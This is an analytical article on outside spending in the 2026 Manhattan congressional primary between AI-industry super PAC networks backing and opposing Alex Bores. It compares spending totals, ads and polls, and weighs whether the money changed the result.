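| Jobs and Democracy PAC, Transformer in December | $15.03 million | $8.16 million | 1.8 to 1 |
| Anthropic-linked groups, adding Dream NYC | $16.9 million | $8.16 million | 2.1 to 1 |
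| All pro-Bores groups, Transformer in June | $19.4 million | $8.15 million | 2.4 to 1 |
| All pro-Bores groups, latest figures added up | $20.4 million | $8.16 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| Leading the Future's claim | $21 million | $8.15 million | 2.6 to 1 |

The first two ratios are better for comparing the two rival networks, because Dream NYC, Larsen's group and Guardrails Alliance were separate from Public First. The ratios for all the groups are better for judging how much advertising reached voters. By the end of the race, Bores had more super PAC money behind him on any of these counts than Leading the Future had spent against him, so it is misleading to present him simply as the underdog in spending.

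### Six months of spending

Bores was the underdog for most of the campaign. The table below gives running totals for the two main spenders. The figures through March and for June 4 come from Transformer, and those for the other dates before the vote come from the log.

| Date | Think Big, against | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | $0.12 million | $0 |
| February 13, 2026 | $1.42 million | $0 |
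| March 31 | $2.42 million | $0.47 million |
| May 29 | $3.98 million | $2.98 million |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| June 5 | $6.3 million | $3.49 million |
| June 13 | $6.80 million | $5.70 million |
| June 17 | $7.81 million | $6.85 million |
| June 19 | $8.15 million | $8.33 million |
| June 22 | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |
| Final | $8.16 million | $13.2–15.03 million |

Think Big spent against Bores for two months before any super PAC reported spending for him. The first to do so was Dream NYC, which on February 13 reported spending $1,332 on text messages. When Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race the following week with plans to spend $450,000, Bloomberg Government put the spending against Bores at $1.1 million. That figure matches Think Big's filings through February 6, and Think Big had reported another $279,000 by February 13.

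In mid-March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* counted $1.95 million spent against Bores and $602,208 spent for him, more than three to one in Leading the Future's favor. Jobs and Democracy PAC then began spending steadily, and its total for Bores passed $1.5 million in late April.

By Transformer's count on June 4, the pro-Bores groups had moved ahead, with $5.50 million spent for him and $4.17 million against him. Of the $5.50 million, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $3.01 million, You Can Push Back spent $1.90 million and Dream NYC spent $581,549.

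But that count narrowly missed Think Big's largest purchase, another $2.13 million against Bores, nearly all of it for television. Think Big reported the spending in a filing dated June 3, and the log added it on June 5, bringing Think Big's total to $6.3 million and making the two sides roughly level again. An article written on June 4 and one written a day later could therefore have disagreed about who was ahead, though both matched the filings available at the time.

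The pro-Bores groups responded with much more spending. You Can Push Back bought $778,768 of television time on June 5, according to its FEC filing. A week later, the Public First super PAC sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $2 million, mostly from Anthropic employees. Jobs and Democracy PAC passed Think Big in spending around June 19.

Between 77% and 80% of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores appeared in filings after the June 4 count, depending on which final total is correct. The share was roughly 70% for all the pro-Bores groups together and 49% for Think Big, even with the June 3 purchase included in the later spending.

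The spending was most lopsided in the last four days. Jobs and Democracy PAC's reported total rose by at least $4.8 million between June 19 and primary day, more than half of what Think Big spent in the entire race. Some of those reports covered ads that had started a day or two earlier. Early voting was well under way by then, so some Democrats had voted before the heaviest advertising for Bores began.

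Think Big's total barely rose in those four days, though Leading the Future had enough money to match the final burst of spending and chose not to. Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million after sending $10 million each to Think Big and its Republican affiliate, according to Axios. Jobs and Democracy PAC had about $1.3 million left.

### Think Big's ads

Think Big's first ad, in December, cost nearly $120,000 and attacked the RAISE Act and state AI rules in general. The second, released in late January with $326,000 in spending, was about immigration. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, it accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations".

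The ad was a strong attack in a heavily Democratic district. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher traveled there that weekend to join the protests. Bores, like most of his rivals, had called for abolishing ICE, so the ad also made him look like a hypocrite.

His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop making "false and defamatory statements". The campaign also wrote to the television stations running the ad and complained that Think Big had booked it too late on a Friday for them to pull it over the weekend. City & State couldn't establish whether any station planned to drop it. Two consultants told the outlet that such letters are fairly common, though campaigns don't send one for every negative ad.

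Bores worked at Palantir while it had a contract with ICE, as City & State had already reported. He says he never worked on that contract and declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he worked on. His campaign said the software in a 2018 database patent that names him helped the department read big banks' loan records.

Josh Vlasto, who speaks for both Leading the Future and Think Big, responded by demanding that Bores disclose what he had worked on, what he had earned, and whether ICE had used any of his work. The last question undercuts Think Big's ad, which had already told voters that Bores built technology for ICE. The ad could fairly have said that he took a salary from a company that worked for ICE, which might have done nearly as much damage in this district.

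Bores's side in turn accused Leading the Future of hypocrisy, because the network was attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir while taking money from Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter who co-founded the company. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, and not to Think Big. City & State called this a technical distinction. If Vlasto was right, Lonsdale gave no more than $250,000, which was all that American Mission had raised directly from donors.

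The Palantir theme continued into April, when City & State (2026) reported an "onslaught" of mailers and ads describing Bores as a former Palantir employee who now wanted to abolish ICE.

### Who started it

Each side said the other had started the spending. Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" began it, and Vlasto told Newsday that his group had predicted "from day one" that they would spend millions on Bores.

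Leading the Future got involved in the race before the super PACs that backed Bores. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future was launching with $100 million and would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. Bores entered the race in October, and Leading the Future named him as its first target in November. Its first ad followed in December. Public First's super PACs launched months after Leading the Future, with the stated aim of countering it, and no super PAC reported spending for Bores until February.

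Vlasto's prediction came true, but that is weak evidence of who started the fight. Public First's leaders said they wanted to protect candidates whom Leading the Future attacked, so announcing a $10 million campaign against Bores was the surest way to attract their money, whether or not they would have backed him otherwise.

Vlasto's argument is stronger when applied to donations to Bores's campaign, which began before Leading the Future named him. Bores raised $1.2 million in his first 24 hours, according to 314 Action, a group that supports scientists running for office. Some of that could have come from Anthropic employees, but they had given his campaign only $186,000 in total by early June. Even if they gave all of it on the first day, which is very unlikely, it would have been less than a sixth of the money raised that day. Anthropic's investors and other allies could have given more,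 but they are harder to identify because the filings list donors' employers and not their investments.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. In 2024 Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and it later endorsed other bills in the state. If Anthropic had not tried to advance such laws, Kovacevich said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

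He may be right about the motive. Investors who saw a competitor helping to write the rules for their industry had a reason to organize. But supporting a bill is ordinary lobbying, and OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz could lobby against it. Leading the Future was the first to go beyond lobbying, when it set up a $100 million fund to defeat legislators. Public First is responsible for most of the escalation in June, when its spending for Bores at least quadrupled in under three weeks.

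### The networks outside Manhattan

Leading the Future spent more nationally. The figures below cover spending through the November election or close to it. Public First's total is again a range because Citation Needed's and Transformer's counts differ.

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on all federal races | $37.6 million | $23.3–26.4 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
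| Share spent on Bores | 22% | About 57% |
| Next-largest beneficiary | Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate: $5.2 million | Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House: $1.6 million |
| Funds the network says it raised | Over $140 million by April | Over $80 million by June, plus $20 million from Anthropic in July |

Leading the Future spread its money widely, mostly in support of candidates, and half of it went to Republicans. Across 50 races nationwide, Bores was the only candidate its super PACs spent money to oppose, which fits the view that the network wanted to make an example of him.

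The Public First network put more than half of its money into one Manhattan primary. It spent about a tenth as much on Foushee, the North Carolina congresswoman it supported in February, as it did on Bores. The money it spent on Bores in June could have funded several more races at the level of Foushee's.

The networks' funds are harder to compare, partly because each network moves money internally. Citation Needed now lists $80.8 million raised by Leading the Future's super PACs, including $5.5 million by Think Big. Only $500,000 of Think Big's amount came from an outside donor, the investor Ron Conway. The other $5 million matches a transfer from Leading the Future that Axios reported in April, so the $80.8 million total almost certainly counts that money twice. Citation Needed's *Networks*, an earlier snapshot, gives $75.8 million, which is probably closer to what the super PACs raised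 from outsiders.

Four people gave nearly all of Leading the Future's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.

Leading the Future claims to have raised much more than those gifts. It said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. By April the figure was more than $140 million. Roughly $65 million of that doesn't appear in the super PACs' receipts. It may include pledges, money for state races and donations to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. If so, much of it would be as hard to check as Public First Action's money.

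These spending totals also omit some of the ways both networks could help candidates. Build American AI paid for "awareness campaigns" about state legislators in eight states, which counted as issue advertising and so did not have to appear in FEC filings. Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing a House candidate in San Francisco, according to the log. The totals also omit the $2 million that reached the Colorado race through another PAC.

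AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks' spending on Bores was more than a quarter of that. Both networks were much less active after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the year's elections.

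### Michael Bloomberg's $10 million

Michael Bloomberg, the biggest individual donor in the Manhattan race, was outside both AI networks. In March, Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) reported that he planned to put about $5 million into a new super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. By primary day he had given $10 million, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* reported (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). That is more than Think Big spent against Bores and nearly three times what Larsen gave to help Bores.

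Campbell and Wuthmann found in FEC records on election night that outside groups had spent more than $39 million in total on the race. The known amounts add up to about that much. The pro-Bores groups had reported roughly $18.5 million by then, Think Big $8.15 million and Bloomberg's group $10 million.

The remaining $2 million came from Nuestro PAC, which works to mobilize Latino voters and was running ads against Lasher. It reported $1.75 million of television and digital advertising on June 8, according to the FEC, and a mailing two days later brought its total to $2,007,998. Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* noted that voters wouldn't learn who had funded the ads until after the election. The money helped Bores to the extent that it hurt his main rival, but it could also have helped Jack Schlossberg or George Conway.

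If Think Big's attacks on Bores mainly benefited Lasher, the other front-runner, then about $18.2 million of outside spending worked in Lasher's favor, including Bloomberg's. Bores's supporters spent between $18.6 million and $20.4 million, or up to $22.4 million with Nuestro PAC's attacks on Lasher. On that assumption, Bores's two-to-one advantage over Leading the Future shrinks to between roughly even and 1.2 to 1 when all the spending that benefited Lasher is counted.

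## Whether the spending helped Bores

Bores lost by four percentage points, but the super PACs that supported him may still have won him a lot of votes. He was polling close to several other candidates in the winter and finished a clear second in June, though much else changed in those months besides the advertising.

### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Campaign's own spending through June 3 |
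|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% | $1.56 million |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% | $1.87 million |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% | $2.66 million |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% | $0.46 million |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% | $5.73 million |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% | $0.27 million |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. With a margin that small, many factors could each have decided the race, and it is hard to rule any of them out.

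Pro-Bores groups together spent between $494 and $542 for each vote he received, depending on which total for Jobs and Democracy PAC is right. The Anthropic-linked groups alone spent between $400 and $448 per vote. These are averages, and most of his voters would probably have supported him anyway. If the ads won him 5,000 extra votes, each of those cost about $4,000.

Conway's campaign shows that outspending opponents does not guarantee a strong result. By early June, it had spent more than the Lasher, Bores and Schwalbe campaigns combined, but he finished fifth, behind Schwalbe, whose budget was less than a tenth of his.

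Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, and also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, Bores's home base. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and carried Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown. He underperformed among the voters who had known him longest, which is a little odd because they least needed a super PAC to introduce him.

### The polls

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor, where known | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
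|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | Probably Leading the Future | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Feb. 25–Mar. 2 | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | Public First Action | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
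| Mar. 9–13 | Hart Research | | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Apr. 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, including other candidates |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |

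In March both AI networks gave polls to Transformer, and each said its poll showed its advertising was working. Public First Action's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, well behind Schlossberg. The pollsters did their interviews within a week of each other in late February, so the race can't have changed much in between.

Brad Carson said that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary". This overstated the result of his own poll. Bores led Lasher by one point among 608 people, which is effectively a tie, and 30% of them were undecided.

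The two polls differ by nine points on Bores's support and 13 on Lasher's, which chance doesn't easily explain in samples of this size. The pollsters probably sampled different populations or used different methods. A pollster has to guess who will vote in a closed primary that most registered Democrats skip, and assuming a younger or older electorate would change the result. Schlossberg's famous name would also help him more among people who weren't paying attention to the race. Some campaign polls describe the candidates before asking for a preference, which helps whoever gets the best description.

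Sponsors also choose which polls to publish. A group that commissions three polls and releases only the most flattering one misleads people even if it reports that poll accurately. There's no evidence that either network did this, but the possibility is a good reason to discount polls that a campaign or super PAC gives to reporters.

Conway's campaign had no stake in the fight between the AI networks, and its poll result for Bores was consistent with Leading the Future's. Hart's poll two weeks later was closer to Public First Action's. Lasher won, so Leading the Future's figure of 6% for him looks the least believable.

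Even two perfect polls would not have shown whether the ads worked, because polls measure Bores's support but not what it would have been without the ads. To estimate the ads' effect, a super PAC could have left a random group of households off its mailing list, then surveyed them and the households that received the mail. The polls that the networks gave Transformer did not include such a comparison.

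Comparing polls by the same pollster is more informative, because its methods are less likely to have changed. Between early March and May, Bores rose by two points in Hart's polls and Lasher by six. In GQR's, Bores rose by 15 and Lasher by 12, partly because fewer people were undecided in May. Schlossberg fell in both. So by mid-May the race was narrowing to Bores and Lasher, both of whom had gained support.

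The last poll ended more than five weeks before the vote, when Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total on Bores. The four May polls averaged about 22% for Bores and 20% for Lasher. Bores finished with 35% and Lasher with 39%, so Lasher gained about 19 points and Bores about 13 during the weeks when the pro-Bores groups did most of their advertising. Lasher also had heavy backing in those weeks, including Michael Bloomberg's money, so the results don't prove that the pro-Bores ads failed, but they make it hard to argue that the ads were very effective.

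### What research says about political ads

Political scientists have measured persuasion by sending mail, callers or ads to randomly chosen voters and comparing them with voters who got nothing. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman drew on 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on how people vote in a general election was zero. Campaigns that reached voters long before election day sometimes changed voters' minds, but the effect faded.

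Party loyalty explains much of this. A lifelong Democrat who gets a leaflet about the Republican candidate already knows how she'll vote. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, though from fewer experiments. Most of the experiments they reviewed tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, but the pro-Bores groups spent mainly on television and digital ads.

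Later studies of advertising itself reached similar conclusions. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed people ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments and found that an ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared places that received different amounts of television advertising and found larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones, which they attributed to voters knowing less about the candidates.

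The Manhattan primary offered close to the best conditions for advertising to sway voters, because few people outside the Upper East Side would have known much about Bores, and he and Lasher agreed on nearly everything. Bores would have won with a two-point shift, which is a large effect by the standards of this research but not implausible for a primary.

But the two front-runners had roughly similar amounts of money behind them if all the outside spending that favored Lasher is counted, including the attacks on Bores. Each side's ads could have persuaded thousands of people, with the effects largely canceling out. The late ads for Bores also probably had less effect per dollar than the early ones, because by June voters might already have seen his name dozens of times.

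### Did the supporting ads make it a two-way race?

The spending helped Bores only if seeing the ads led more people to support him than would have otherwise.

The best argument that the spending helped Bores is that without it he would have had to answer Think Big's attacks much earlier. His campaign placed no ads of its own until May 11, by which time Think Big had been attacking him for five months, and it had raised only $3.65 million by June 3. Without the super PACs, he might have run out of money in April, or spent the spring known as the Palantir candidate with no television ads to counter that description.

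The timing of Bores's rise fits less well with the idea that the ads caused it. Two polls had him at 19% or 20% by mid-March, when the pro-Bores groups had spent only about $600,000. In mid-May he was still at 20% or 21% in three of four polls. If the ads caused his rise, most of their effect must have come either very early, from little spending, or in the last five weeks, when Lasher rose faster.

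Bores also had help unrelated to the super PACs. Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades, endorsed him in February. Much of organized labor also endorsed him, including the city's teachers' union, the municipal workers of District Council 37 and the state AFL-CIO. Unions can reach their members who vote in the district without buying airtime. Schlossberg's disorganized campaign also helped, since Bores could win over voters it lost.

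Bores would almost certainly have finished second without the ads. He beat Schlossberg by 25,918 votes. Even if every voter the ads won over would otherwise have picked Schlossberg, the ads would have had to be worth 12 points to make the difference, far more than one would expect from this research. The ads seem likely to have turned a distant second into a close one, though guesses of their effect as low as one point or as high as six are defensible.

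### Did Leading the Future's attacks backfire?

Many people who followed the race thought the spending helped Bores. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper 2026), published the day before the vote, said Bores had gained support after the group targeted him. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw because his popularity had "surged" after he became a target.

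Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, made the boldest version of the argument in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

The attacks would have helped Bores only if they made him better known, and if enough of the people who heard about him that way liked him for it to more than make up for the votes he lost to the attacks.

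The period from December until mid-February allows a rough check, because Think Big was advertising against Bores and no super PAC was advertising for him. By February 6, Think Big had spent about $1.1 million, and a poll taken that week had Bores at 9%. The public polls don't go back far enough to show whether he had been lower before the attacks. The pollster probably worked for Leading the Future, which is a reason for caution, but the poll at least doesn't support Calvin.

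The content of the ads is another problem for the backfire theory. By late January, Think Big was telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores had built technology for ICE. Voters might admire a candidate whom AI investors were trying to defeat for writing a safety law, but the ads didn't present Bores that way, so voters had to learn elsewhere who was funding the ads.

They could learn it from the news, from Bores, and eventually from the groups supporting him. This indirect version of the argument is much better. Leading the Future's announcement in November turned an obscure assemblyman into a national story, gave him a campaign theme, and helped bring in money from Chris Larsen and Public First. A group that spends $8 million against a candidate and attracts $20 million to his side has made an expensive mistake, even if its ads persuaded everyone who saw them.

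Calvin also noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate when Bores lost, and took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused his defeat. This is thin evidence, because the winner had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so the group had little to celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework.

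The attacks may instead have hurt Bores. He lost by so little that they would have caused his defeat if they moved 2,152 voters to Lasher, at about $3,800 per voter. The polls and the result don't rule this out. The attacks could also have made Bores a contender in the winter and then caused his defeat in June.

### Did the supporting money hurt him?

Lasher and Schlossberg both used the June debates to tell voters that Bores had technology money behind him too. This criticism would have made the support harmful to Bores overall only if it turned more voters away from him than the ads won over.

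Candidates don't usually spend debate time on attacks they think are useless, so his rivals presumably believed this one was working. The later campaign somewhat supports their judgment. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. In a North Carolina House race, one ad attacked the Republican candidate, Laurie Buckhout, for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to believe this message wins, but it fairly points out that campaigns test messages before paying to air them.

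But Buckhout's support came from Leading the Future, and an attack on her could link the money to an unpopular policy. Bores's supporters, by contrast, wanted stricter rules for AI companies. It's not obvious whether most voters who disliked AI companies would be more annoyed by the ones attacking him or by the people from Anthropic helping him.

Rivals also attack whoever they think is ahead. City & State's Annie McDonough took the joint attacks on Bores's backers as a sign that he was the front-runner. If she was right, the attacks are evidence that he already had strong support, though they may also have reduced it.

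No public poll asked his opponents' voters whether the money had put them off. Bores did lag behind Lasher in the final weeks, when both the spending and the complaints about it were at their height, but there are plenty of other explanations for that:

- Lasher had Jerry Nadler, the governor and many local clubs behind him, and the Upper West Side votes heavily. It had already carried Nadler past Maloney when redistricting threw the two together in 2022.
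- Two candidates who dropped out, Liam Elkind and Erik Bottcher, endorsed Lasher.
- Bloomberg's $10 million paid for a large campaign on Lasher's side.
- Months of mail and television about Palantir may simply have worked.

AI was also a weak issue to build a campaign on. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but also a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Those are national figures, and Manhattan may differ. But even a voter who cared only about AI had little reason to prefer Bores, because Lasher supported the same law. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described Bores as having tried to win one of the country's wealthiest districts on anti-AI sentiment, and by that description four points is a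 good result.

Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in March, Transformer noted, although no poll did. The networks had spent about $2.5 million between them by then. Traders were apparently betting on endorsements and geography. The AI groups and their allies went on to spend about $26 million more on advertising, and Lasher won, as the traders had expected.

Super PACs spent $46 million on New York City's June 2025 primary and lost most of the competitive races in which they invested heavily, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). The comparison with Bores's race is loose because city candidates can get public matching funds and congressional candidates can't. The losses also don't show that the spending hurt the candidates it was meant to help, because super PACs tend to put the most money into the races they are most afraid of losing.

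The money probably lost Bores some votes but won him more. Without it, he would still have faced $8 million of attacks funded by technology money, with very little to answer them.

### "We win either way"

Carson summed up the race as "We win either way". That follows from what he had said the money was for, even if it sounds like an excuse. If the aim was to show politicians that someone would defend them after they took on the AI industry, Public First had done that by the time the ads appeared, whether or not Bores won.

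The winner's views on AI also limited the damage to supporters of regulation. Rogelberg reported that Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so they probably still gained a reliable vote in Congress. Leading the Future defeated Bores but failed to keep a supporter of the RAISE Act out of the seat. However, Lasher was a supporter throughout the race, so if Public First considered him acceptable, $15 million was a lot to spend on trying to elect Bores instead.

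Adam Kovacevich thought that both networks had come up short, and that Public First had missed its chance to boast of electing a champion of regulation. But he told Rogelberg it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

The signal would work only if other legislators expected to receive similar protection themselves. They might have been encouraged that an assemblyman could write a strict AI bill, withstand months of attacks and come within 4,303 votes of winning the primary. But they might also have noticed that he lost despite one of the largest outside efforts to support a candidate in the history of House primaries, and concluded that a committee member from Ohio was unlikely to get $20 million in support.

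Axios found some early evidence for the optimists. On the day of the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his race for the State Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned openly against AI super PAC money. Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't "proving politically toxic". But Fiefia had been defiant all along, and this argument depends on the legislators who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

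Some people who wanted strict AI rules disliked the strategy for other reasons. Adam Green of Guardrails Alliance's sister group had already said that a campaign backed by Anthropic's money couldn't credibly attack other AI companies. Joshua Achiam, known for his work on AI safety at OpenAI, warned that candidates might reject AI money. That would be a serious problem for a network like Public First, because sensible candidates would turn down its help, while Leading the Future could keep running attack ads without anyone's consent.

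Public First's donors, at least, weren't discouraged. On June 30, the nonprofit announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers credited to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favored regulation. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Carson said in a release that Axios quoted. Those ten days began before the vote, so some of the money may have come from people who still hoped Bores would win. Anthropic's second $20 million, which the company says can't be used in elections, came three weeks later.

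### The networks' records through November

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. CNBC reported after the New York vote that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two primaries were still undecided, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Bores, whom it opposed, had also lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and won all but Bores's.

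These records are less impressive than they look, because both networks mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually supported incumbents, who rarely lose. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, had used the same method and claimed a success rate of about 92% for 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

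In her tracker's *Election results*, White looked at primary spending by crypto and AI groups in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. They spent the most where they were least sure of winning, and Bores's race is the clearest example for the AI groups.

Public First's primary record was poor by that measure. It won 10 of its 11 races but lost the one on which it spent more than half of its money.

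November was harder for both networks. The table lists the closely watched races in which one of them had spent money. Most of the data comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What the network did | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Buckhout lost |
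| Colorado 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Stan reported that Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Guardrails Alliance, which had spent $250,000 on Bores in June, spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost. Republicans did badly in close races that year regardless of who paid for their ads, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money in particular.

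Both networks had become much more cautious by then. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge argued that the New York primary had pushed the industry out of public view. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Data centers may have mattered more than Bores did, since public anger about them grew over the summer. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

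Public First also pulled back, which is harder to explain because Carson told CNBC in July that his group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. Its super PACs finished with 14. A lack of money can't fully explain this, because the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by June and passed only about $24 million to its super PACs through September. Kovacevich had said in June that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon", and no similar battle followed in 2026.
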